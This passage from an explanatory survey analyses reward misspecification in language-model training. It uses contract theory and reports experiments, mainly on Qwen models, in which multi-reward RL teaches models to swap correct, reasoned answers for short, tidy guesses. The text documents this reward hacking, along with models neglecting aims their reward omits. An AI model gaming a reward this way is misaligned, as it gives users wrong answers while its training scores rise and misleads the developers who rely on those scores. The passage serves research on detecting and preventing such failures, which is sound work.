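These tasks are substitutes because effort on one raises the cost of effort on the other. Tasks are complements when effort on one lowers the cost of effort on the other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares this distinction to how different qualities of an AI system's output constrain one another. With complements, C12 is negative, and rewarding the measured task also increases effort on the unmeasured one. If the ratio is −0.5, each extra unit of effort on basic skills brings half a unit of higher-order teaching, and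 the best rate rises to 1.5.

Some aims for language models are probably complementary. Careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so a reward for accuracy alone could improve coherence too. The correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 ratings may be a sign that those two aims are also complementary. But that correlation describes existing responses, and it may weaken once training optimizes heavily for one of the two.

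Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which the best contract contains no incentive pay. Homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be very disruptive. Suppose nobody can measure courtesy or attention to detail, the job is worthless without them, and the builder's cost depends only on total effort. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. A fixed wage is better, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

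This result holds only if the builder does some work for the fixed wage alone and divides it as the homeowner asks. The closest equivalent for a language model is any honesty or courtesy it has learned from pretraining and human-written examples before reinforcement learning begins. A strong reward for something else can do a lot of damage if the model has learned a lot of this behavior, but if it has learned none, the developer loses little by rewarding what it can measure.

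Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the same lesson to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a fast journey without crashes or speeding, but not cooperation with other drivers. The developer may therefore do better to reward fast journeys less strongly than it could, and sometimes to leave a measurable outcome out of the reward.

### When the measure favours the wrong effort

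A measure can also distort effort without leaving out any part of the job. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that contracts based on a measure other than the principal's objective generally fall short of the best outcome, even when the agent is risk-neutral. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective. In Baker's model, agents put their effort into the wrong situations.

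Suppose a support worker answers hard and easy questions in equal numbers. A unit of effort on a hard question is worth 3 to the customer and raises the customer's rating by 1. On an easy question, it is worth 1 and raises the rating by 3. Effort of e costs the worker e²/2. The ideal is 3 units of effort on each hard question and 1 on each easy one, which is worth 2.5 per question on average after costs.

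If the principal pays b per rating point, the worker puts b units into hard questions and 3b into easy ones. The best choice of b is 0.6, which is worth only 0.9 per question. Changing b scales both kinds of effort together, so no rate can correct the balance between them. A developer who can change only the weight of a single flawed reward signal is in a similar position.

### Why rewards leave things out

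Developers could avoid much of this by rewarding everything the principal wants, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call reward misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They compare rewards with contracts, which lawyers and economists have long regarded as incomplete because the parties can't foresee every situation, extra terms take time and money to write, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Similarly, reward designers can't think of everything, engineering is expensive, and researchers don't know how to score some qualities.

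Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. If a vase is in its path, it knocks the vase over, because the reward covers only boxes. A person hired to move the boxes would walk around the vase. Human contracts contain implied terms, which courts, employers, reputation and the worker's own conscience help to enforce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need some way of consulting norms outside their reward. A language model starts out better able to do this than the robot, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing, but reinforcement learning may weaken that ability.

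### Running the other aims down

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove how bad the results of an incomplete reward can be. In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, which we can treat as the principal's aims, and the principal wants more of each. A constraint limits the attributes jointly, and increasing any one of them uses up some of the shared capacity. The designer writes a proxy reward that includes only some of the attributes, and an AI system then changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as far as it can.

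They illustrate this with a service that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the researchers' plot, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

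To see why, suppose that no attribute can go below zero and that the service starts with high diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Until the principal's utility peaks, the added revenue and engagement are worth more to the principal than the lost diversity and well-being. After that, the proxy keeps rising, but the principal loses more than it gains and ends up worse off than at the start.

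Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 covers the last row. If optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy leaves out falls to its minimum. If the system settled with diversity above its minimum, it could still raise its proxy score by lowering diversity slightly and using the room to increase revenue, so it would not have settled. This holds for any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, so changing the weights within the proxy makes no difference to the attributes outside it. The theorem doesn't establish that the outcome is bad, because the minimum might be acceptable.

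In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when optimising any incomplete proxy can bring the principal's utility down to any given level. The condition is that, for every u, the set of possible states that give the principal utility of at least u is compact, which means that it contains its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if the world changes far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower when the omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

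For example, suppose that two aims, s1 and s2, can add up to at most 0, and that the principal's utility is −e^(−s1) − e^(−s2), so each further loss on an aim lowers utility more than the last. The best state is (0, 0), where utility is −2. If the proxy includes only s1 and the minimum of s2 is −1, the system ends at (1, −1), where utility is about −3.1. If the minimum is −5, it ends at (5, −5), where utility is about −148. But if utility were s1 + s2, the system could keep raising s1 and lowering s2 by the same amount without changing the principal's utility. The set of acceptable states would then be unbounded, and the theorem would not guarantee any harm.

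The damage from leaving an aim without a reward signal depends on how far performance on that aim can fall and how steeply the losses grow as it does. If no signal covers brevity, the worst result is probably a tiresome essay, but leaving safety uncovered could be much worse.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a shared resource. Its agent chooses among a huge number of outcomes to get the highest proxy score. The paper proves that unless the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the principal's true preferences, a capable enough agent will do worse than one that knows nothing about its environment or those preferences. The minimum grows as individual outcomes become harder to attain. However, the main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another,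 and the extension allows only a crude kind of generalisation. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so the minimum may be lower in practice.

They also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, limited optimisation of even a poor proxy can improve on the starting point. They limit the KL divergence from a starting policy, as in standard RLHF. The table shows roughly why this helps, since the principal wants the service to stop at the middle row. But the theorem only proves that a suitable proxy and limit exist, and a developer still has to find them.

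### Changing the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies relax the assumption that the designer specifies one proxy and then does nothing more. If the system could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy would be a gain for the principal. This is hard to arrange because the set of omitted attributes is large and partly unknown.

The designer can instead check the state of the world at regular intervals and then change the proxy or switch the system off. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the system greatly reduces an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the designer's safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as much as raising the proxy requires.

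The designer should then include the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra room it takes up. In the content example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designer should reward revenue and engagement. A company that cared only about money would have rewarded the same two attributes, so the benefit comes from stopping at (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are 0.1 and the guarantee no longer holds.

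The guarantee also requires the system to move slowly compared with how often the designer checks. If updating is combined with holding the omitted attributes constant, the process provably converges to the best state for the principal. In every version, the designer must be able to see the omitted aims, because updating doesn't help an aim that nobody looks at.

The nearest equivalent in language-model training is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons of the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. Over successive rounds, the smaller reward models matched the larger one more closely, and overoptimisation (gains on the trained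 reward that did not appear in the larger model's scores) tended to shrink. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives.

For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. When a round began from the previous round's policy, training often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. These results are encouraging about errors in a proxy, but less so about aims the proxy omits, because collecting more of the annotators' choices won't add an aim that those choices never reflect.

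### Is neglect inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI training and conclude that some neglect is unavoidable. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort among several aims, and effort on each aim has diminishing returns. It behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the aims, with these effective weights:

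- λr + (1 − λ)w for an aim that the reward covers
- (1 − λ)w for an aim that it does not

Here w is how much the principal values the aim, r is the aim's weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of behaviour that the reward drives. The rest reflects the principal's aims as the system has already absorbed them. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation.

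In a simple example, the principal values two aims equally, so w is 1 for both. Effort e on an aim produces an output of 2√e, and the total effort budget is 1. The reward covers only Aim 1, with r = 1. If λ = 0.8, the effective weights are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 for Aim 1 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Aim 2. The system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 1 to 0.04, so Aim 1 gets about 96 per cent and Aim 2 about 4 per cent.

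| λ | Effort on Aim 1 | Effort on Aim 2 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Principal's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0.89 | 2.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 0.39 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

With λ = 0.8, the principal loses about 17 per cent of the best possible value, because Aim 2 almost disappears and the improvement in Aim 1 is too small to make up for it.

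Wang and Huang summarise such distortions with an index, an aim's effective weight divided by w. Here it is 1 for Aim 1 and 0.2 for Aim 2. A developer can estimate the index before releasing a model, because the gradient of a reward model shows how strongly each quality affects the score. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy. If annotators can't distinguish uncomfortable truths from pleasing errors, the reward gives user satisfaction too much weight compared with accuracy, so satisfaction has the higher index.

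They also wrongly treat an index of 1 as the line between too much effort and too little. In the example, the index for Aim 1 is exactly 1, yet effort on it rises from 0.5 to 0.96. If r were 0.5, the index would be 0.6 and effort would still be 0.9. Because the budget is fixed, only the relative sizes of the indices matter, so halving all of them would change nothing.

The word "inevitable" depends on more than Wang and Huang's axiom that evaluation produces fewer numbers than there are aims. That axiom is hard to dispute, but the effective weights depend on a stronger assumption, that some aims have no effect on the reward at all. A weighted sum of all the principal's aims is a single number that every aim affects, and if the weights are the principal's own, maximising it gives the principal the best available policy. Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score could cover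 everything, and reply that such a score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But one direction is enough if it matches the principal's weights.

The model also assumes that effort on one aim does nothing for the others. If effort on Aim 1 instead adds as much to Output 2 as to Output 1, the loss at λ = 0.8 falls from 17 per cent to about 4 per cent. Wang and Huang accept that such links reduce the distortion, but expect some of it to remain unless the correlation is perfect. The proof also doesn't show that the loss is large. In the original example with λ = 0.05, the loss is about 0.03 per cent.

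They expect the problem to grow as AI agents use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If a tenth of the pairs interact, there are at least 14.5 qualities to evaluate with 10 tools and at least 595 with 100 tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. But this may not increase harm, since many of the extra qualities may matter little or improve along with the others.

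### Efficient and still bad

In the worked example, the system uses its whole budget at every value of λ, so it can't improve one output without taking effort from the other. Every row of the table is therefore Pareto-efficient on the principal's aims, including the last, in which Aim 2 gets nothing. These papers leave that point implicit.

The same is true of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Every attribute takes up some of the shared room, so once the room is full, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The recommendation service ends at a Pareto-efficient point that is worse for the principal than its starting point. The state with a utility of −148 is also Pareto-efficient.

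These outcomes can have two of the four properties in the previous section, stability and Pareto efficiency on the aims, and still be far from the best available policy. New weights would normally fix a wrong trade-off like this, but here the neglected aim has no signal to weight. The developer can still weaken the signals it has. In the worked example, a reward weight of zero would restore the even split, but only because of the model's assumption that the rest of the system's behaviour already reflects the principal's values perfectly.

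A developer who checks only for dominated outcomes will therefore miss this kind of harm. Someone has to measure the neglected aim and decide what it is worth, and researchers often don't. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure, and found that only 70 measured any quality beyond the one they targeted. Kadam also re-ran ten techniques on four models, including a loop that feeds the issues a code analyser finds back to the model. With the same amount of computation, the loop did better than generating several programs and picking the best, but only on the analyser's count of issues. A separate judge rated the loop's code lower on every model.

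## Why does training drift toward the easiest reward?

Training can raise a model's scores on the easy rewards while the model gets worse at the main task. This can happen even when every aim has its own reward signal and each signal accurately measures something the principal wants.

Training can drift toward easier rewards within a few steps. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* describes a run on mathematics problems that gave equal weight to rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40, the combined reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, out of a possible 3, while the accuracy part fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Format and length together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of 2, as the model wrote short, well-formatted answers that were usually wrong.

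A short, tidy, wrong answer scores 2 and a short, tidy, correct one scores 3, so the model was not giving the best possible response. But a model can't produce correct answers at will. On problems from the AIME, a hard competition, one of the models in the same experiments started with scores of 0.26 for accuracy, 0.09 for format and 0.26 for length, a total of 0.61. Hard problems need long answers, and many responses hit the length limit before they were finished. Short, tidy guesses would more than triple that total, even if they were always wrong.

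### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, worked out when training on a combined score raises any one of the objectives in it. Take a single prompt and a small training step, with the KL penalty measured from the current policy. As in standard RLHF, the best new policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

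p(y) × e^(η s(y))

Here p(y) is the current probability, s(y) is the combined score and η is the size of the step. If η is small, e^(η s) is roughly 1 + η s. Dividing by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

new p(y) ≈ p(y) × (1 + η (s(y) − average s))

Responses that score above average gain probability and the rest lose it. To find what happens to one objective, multiply both sides by its reward r(y) and add up over all the responses:

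change in average r ≈ η × (average of r × s − average r × average s) = η × Cov(r, s)

The last term is the covariance between r and the combined score, which is positive if responses with a high combined score also tend to have a high r. So an objective rises when this covariance is positive and falls when it is negative. With many prompts, the covariance is an average over them.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

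Cov(r1, s) = w1 Var(r1) + w2 Cov(r1, r2) + ... + wK Cov(r1, rK)

The first part is the objective's own variance, which is never negative, and the others show whether the other rewards help or hinder it. A pass-or-fail reward that succeeds with probability q has a variance of q(1 − q). Suppose a model is correct 5 per cent of the time and brief 50 per cent of the time, the two are unrelated, and the developer weights them equally. The variances are 0.0475 and 0.25, so early in training brevity rises more than five times as fast as correctness, despite the equal weights.

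Lu and Jiang illustrate a falling objective with a model that has only two answers to a prompt. Suppose one is careful and correct but long and untidy, and the other is a wrong guess that is short and tidy. If correctness, brevity and format each have a weight of one third, the careful answer scores 1/3 and the guess scores 2/3. Each training step then multiplies the odds of guessing by e^(η/3). With η = 0.3, a model that starts out guessing 10 per cent of the time does so 50 per cent of the time after 22 steps and 90 per cent after 44, so its accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

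If p is the probability of guessing, the covariance between correctness and the combined score is −p(1 − p)/3. At the start this is −0.03, so the law predicts that accuracy will fall by 0.009 in the first step. The exact fall is 0.0094. Accuracy falls fastest when p is 0.5. After that the covariance shrinks towards zero because few careful answers remain. A covariance near zero can therefore mean either that nothing is wrong or that guessing has already replaced most careful answers.

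### Nine ways to combine three rewards

A developer might try to avoid this drift with a more complex formula than a weighted sum. Lu and Jiang tested nine methods. Five combine the rewards: a weighted sum, a Lagrangian method (which raises a reward's weight when the reward misses a target), smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, PAMA and dynamic reward weighting. Four combine the gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO. Lu and Jiang also tested their own method, COVER, which adjusts the weights using the covariance.

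The main test used math problems from MATH-500, with rewards for accuracy, clarity (a boxed answer and visible steps) and conciseness. A response counted as concise if it was shorter than the average training response so far. This standard got stricter as responses got shorter, which may have made the drift worse than a fixed limit would have.

Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15 per cent of its range while another objective improves. Interference occurred in 18 of 20 runs on two small Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. All nine methods except PAMA lost at least 0.10 from their peak accuracy, and MGDA lost 0.42 on one of the models. PAMA lost little because it barely learned the task. The Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods did best of the nine on the base model, ending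 at 0.44, but their responses were three to four times as long as COVER's. In ten runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum showed interference.

Accuracy can also fall because reinforcement learning is unstable, even with a single reward. To check this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone:

| Reward | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
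| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Instability explains some of the fall, but most of it came from adding the other rewards. The combined run still ended far above its starting accuracy of 0.02, so "degrades" here means a drop from the peak. Under every method except PAMA, the instruction-tuned version of the model ended below its starting accuracy of 0.48, at between 0.38 and 0.46.

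The pattern also appeared outside mathematics. When training gave equal weight to passing tests and conciseness, the share of programs that passed fell from 0.565 to 0.424, and the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They covered much less of the reference summary but scored far higher on faithfulness, measured as the share of a summary's words that also appear in the reference.

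Lu and Jiang found that the gradients of their objectives were mostly aligned or unrelated, unlike in the simulated control tasks of Ambadkar and colleagues. Researchers who combine objectives often look for gradients that point in opposing directions, but a method that only resolves such conflicts has few to resolve here.

### Why did Qwen2.5 degrade and Qwen3 mostly not?

Models of similar size moved in different directions, so size was not the reason. Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51, and Ministral-8B fell from 0.74 to 0.51. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 0.31 to 0.80 and became more concise at the same time.

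Lu and Jiang offer an explanation based on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires that

½ × (size of the gradient)² ≥ μ × (best possible score − current score)

for some positive number μ. If this holds, the gradient can vanish only when the combined score is at its best, so training cannot stall at a poor policy that collects the easy rewards. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the condition holds with a μ that grows with

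p* / (1 − p*) × s*

where p* is the probability that the model gives the best response and s* is that response's combined score. A second term, for the pull of all the other responses, reduces μ and can make it negative. It also matters whether the gradients from different tokens reinforce each other or cancel out. On this account, Qwen3 improves on everything because it was already closer to good answers, and Qwen2.5 stalls.

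This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Lu and Jiang did not measure μ for any model because it would take too much computation, and they see the theorem mainly as a way of thinking about the problem. Any single long answer has a tiny probability. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 90 per cent, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.003 per cent, so μ may be negative for Qwen3 as well unless the other constants are very large. The condition also concerns only the combined score, which can reach its maximum while one objective falls.

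### What the law misses

The covariance law also fails to predict most of the performance drops that Lu and Jiang observed. Accuracy covaried negatively with the combined score on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts in MATH-500 and on none in the programming task, yet performance fell on both. Lu and Jiang point out that the law describes a single training step and can't predict the result of many.

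On the programming task, though, the covariance between passing and the combined score could not have been negative, because both rewards were 0 or 1 and had equal weights. If each weight is 1, a program that passes its tests always scores at least 1, and one that fails scores at most 1. The law therefore predicts that the pass rate will never fall, but it fell by a quarter.

A likely reason is that the law assumes a training step can change the probability of each response separately, but a neural network learns more general habits. If it learns to write shorter programs, it shortens the ones that would have worked along with the ones that would not. Whether training strengthens a habit then depends on the habit's average reward, including the times when it fails.

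### Guessing pays more reliably than solving

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, built a small model of exactly this situation. A policy chooses between three actions. One does nothing useful. The auxiliary-favouring action, which we can call guessing, always earns the auxiliary reward, such as brevity, and earns the primary reward, correctness, with probability η. (This η is unrelated to the step size above.) The primary-favouring action, solving, earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if the attempt fails. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the two useful actions compare as follows:

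| | Guess | Solve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correct but long | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Short but wrong | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Average correctness | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Average brevity | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.55 | 0.505 |

Guessing wins, although solving is correct nine times as often. The two actions do equally well when they earn both rewards. The rest of the time, guessing always earns one reward and solving earns one only 90 per cent of the time. In general, the gap in average reward is

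(1 − η) × (1 − ρ) × (reward for one success − reward for none)

which here is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045. Guessing stays ahead until solving never fails (ρ = 1) or every response earns both rewards (η = 1).

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO training then ends with the model always guessing, whatever it did at the start. This holds for any symmetric rule, meaning one that gives the same total reward when the two signals are swapped, as long as one success gets more reward than none and two get at least as much as one. The proof uses the fact that raising a response's reward never lowers its GRPO advantage. Guessing never gets less reward than solving in matched circumstances, so its average advantage is higher whatever the current policy is.

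The drift can be slow and hard to spot. In one calculation, the policy starts by doing nothing useful 50 per cent of the time, solving 45 per cent and guessing 5 per cent. It solves more often at first, because solving earns more reward than doing nothing. Guessing becomes dominant later, reaching 99 per cent after about 10,000 steps. If the principal's true reward is 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity, solving is worth 0.83 and guessing 0.19, so the principal sees real progress before the true reward falls.

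The theorem covers average updates in a three-action policy with no sampling noise. It does not cover unequal weights or MO-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that standardises each signal separately before adding them up. In the case above, the policy trained with MO-GRPO also ended up guessing, but with η = 0.2 and the same starting point, it kept solving.

### What happened in real training

To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on hard math problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The primary reward was 1 for a correct final answer, and the auxiliary reward was 1 for a response of fewer than 200 tokens. The runs differed only in how they combined the two rewards. The results below are for Qwen3-4B on 1,498 held-out problems. Pass@4 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

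| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Smaller of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Lagrangian | 0.222 | 9 | 0.206 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Equal sum, without dividing by σ | 0.212 | 9 | 0.196 |
| Distance to the group's Pareto front | 0.203 | 9 | 0.194 |

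Every combination of rewards taught the model to write an answer with no working. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on correctness alone reasoned for 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. When trained on the equal sum of the rewards, it wrote "1" in eight tokens. The Qwen3-4B model made nearly the same guess on each attempt, so it solved 22 per cent of problems in four attempts, compared with 20.7 per cent in one.

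The guessing models still beat the untrained Qwen3-4B, which had a pass@4 of 0.076 and often ran out of tokens. A developer who compared them only with the untrained model would have seen large gains on both rewards. The loss shows up only in comparison with the run trained on correctness alone.

The method in the last row of the table is designed to produce Pareto-efficient responses by giving the highest reward to those on the Pareto front of their own group. But a short wrong answer is on that front unless the group also contains a short correct one, so the method rewards guesses that it should discourage.

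A KL penalty didn't help either. With β = 0.01, the model still learned to guess, and with β = 1 it hardly changed from its starting point. Li and colleagues tried only these two values, so a value in between might have done better.

Programming gave similar results. With equal rewards for correctness and for running in under 60 milliseconds, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when trained for correctness alone and 0.459 before training. For Qwen3-1.7B it was 0.096, compared with 0.325 and 0.176.

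The drift was weaker on easier problems. Li and colleagues gave two Llama models problems they could already solve about half the time, with a reward for staying under 128 tokens. Several combinations again produced bare guesses, but others kept an accuracy of 0.55 to 0.62 by fitting some reasoning into the limit. Rewarding correctness alone gave an accuracy of 0.766. Difficulty may also explain why Qwen3 degrades here but mostly improves in Lu and Jiang's tests, since Qwen3-4B's initial accuracy on the problems used here was only 0.049.

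### How a small weight disappears

In the 0.9/0.1 run, a correct answer earned nine times as much as a short one, yet the model still ended up with short answers at the expense of correctness. The final policy also scored poorly on the developer's own formula. It answered 20 per cent of problems correctly in a single attempt and its answers were always short, which is worth 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The policy trained on correctness alone, with 50.3 per cent correct and 19.9 per cent short, would have scored 0.47.

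Training drifts toward the easiest reward because GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose a group has eight responses, none correct and two short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the short ones earn 0.1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation about 0.043, so each short response has an advantage of (0.1 − 0.025)/0.043, or about 1.73. If the weight were 0.001, the mean and standard deviation would both be a hundred times smaller, and the advantage would still be 1.73. In general, if K of n responses are short and none is correct, each short response has an advantage of √((n − K)/K), which does not depend on the weight.

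The weight matters again once the group contains a correct answer. Here is the advantage of a short wrong response in that group, and in one where a long correct answer replaces one of the long wrong ones:

| Weights (correctness, brevity) | No correct response | One correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | +1.73 | −0.13 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | +1.73 | −0.36 |

If a model answers 4.9 per cent of problems correctly and all the problems are equally hard, about 67 per cent of groups of eight answers will contain no correct one. From those groups, the model can learn only to be brief. As its answers get shorter, it has fewer chances to discover a long solution that works.

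Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be to avoid guessing in their three-action model when no response can earn both rewards. At ρ = 0.9, any auxiliary weight below the primary one is safe. At ρ = 0.3, if the policy already leans towards guessing, even a weight a thousand times smaller than the primary one leads to guessing. Without the division by σ, the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary one must be below ρ. Li and colleagues ran this variant, Dr.GRPO, only with equal weights, so they did not test whether a small weight would be safe with it in a real model.

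The same sensitivity appeared with a deliberately flawed auxiliary reward, given whenever the final answer was a negative number. About 5 per cent of the problems have a negative answer. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the auxiliary reward, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but Qwen3-1.7B fell to 0.040. On the smaller model, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 ended with nearly all the answers negative, and smaller weights only delayed this. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the equally weighted sum matched the correctness-only run for most of training before its accuracy collapsed to 0.044, so a run that looks healthy halfway through may still collapse.

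### Why training does not climb back

Removing the reward for brevity once responses were short enough did not prevent the model from finishing the Lagrangian run with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. The run aimed for half of the responses to be short, and lowered the weight on brevity whenever more than half were. The weight reached zero about 20 steps after the model passed the target, leaving correctness as the only reward.

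By then the model had probably stopped producing anything else. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all make the same guess. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* calls this "shortcut lock-in". Correct answers become so rare in the model's own samples that training can hardly reinforce them.

Training on the smaller of the two rewards, which gives credit only to responses that are both correct and short, also ended in guessing, even though a wrong guess earns nothing. Guesses were right about a fifth of the time, whereas the untrained model gave a short correct answer only 0.3 per cent of the time, so guessing was the quickest way to raise the reward. The run finished with 20.5 per cent of responses correct and short, while another method in the same experiments reached 33.2 per cent. Training had stopped too early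 at a local optimum, even though the reward describes what the principal wants quite well.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a related failure in experiments that gave a brevity bonus only to correct answers and varied the penalty for the length of wrong ones. Larger penalties generally made responses shrink faster. But even with no penalty, a run with a different random initialisation collapsed midway through training. A run counted as collapsed if its reasoning became very short and its accuracy stayed at least 5 per cent below its peak for 200 steps. Restricting the bonus to correct answers therefore reduces the risk of collapse but does not remove it.

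### Dominated, or the wrong trade-off?

In the three-action model, guessing is Pareto-efficient on both the signals and the aims, if the aims are correctness and brevity. Guessing scores 0.10 on correctness and 1.00 on brevity, while solving scores 0.91 and 0.10, so neither dominates the other. The principal gets the wrong trade-off between the two aims. With ρ = 0.9, this is a loss for any principal who values correctness at least 12 per cent more than brevity, because solving would be better.

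For the real models, the answer depends on what brevity is for. The table shows single-attempt results for Qwen3-4B, including trust-anchored gating, a method that pays for brevity only when the answer is correct:

| Training reward | Correct | Short | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.118 |
| Equal sum | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.207 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.332 |

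If the principal wants short responses whether or not they are right, nothing dominates the equal sum, because its responses are already short 100 per cent of the time. But few people want a nine-token wrong answer. If the aims are correct answers and short correct answers, the equal sum scores (0.207, 0.207) and gating scores (0.438, 0.332). Gating therefore dominates the equal sum on these aims, whereas on the signals themselves the equal sum is only a wrong trade-off.

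The programming results for Qwen3-1.7B are worse still. Training on the equal sum of correctness and speed gave a pass@4 of 0.096, and 4.3 per cent of programs were both correct and faster than the human reference solution. Training on correctness alone gave 0.325 and 10.3 per cent, so rewarding speed produced fewer fast, working programs than ignoring it. On Qwen3-4B, the equal sum produced slightly more of these programs than correctness alone, 20.1 per cent against 16.4, but a much lower pass@4, so there the principal faced a trade-off.

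Most of Lu and Jiang's mathematics results also look like trade-offs. Trained on all three rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base answered 36 per cent of problems correctly, using 113 tokens on average. Trained on accuracy alone, it answered 54 per cent correctly, using 505. Someone who pays for every token might reasonably choose the first. It is harder to imagine anyone choosing the four-token summaries, although they are also Pareto-efficient if faithfulness and conciseness count as aims in their own right.

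In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, training with equal weights seems to have produced an outcome that was dominated on the signals themselves. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with fixed weights of 1.5 on accuracy and 0.75 each on format and length. Averaged over three sets of test problems, the results out of 100 were:

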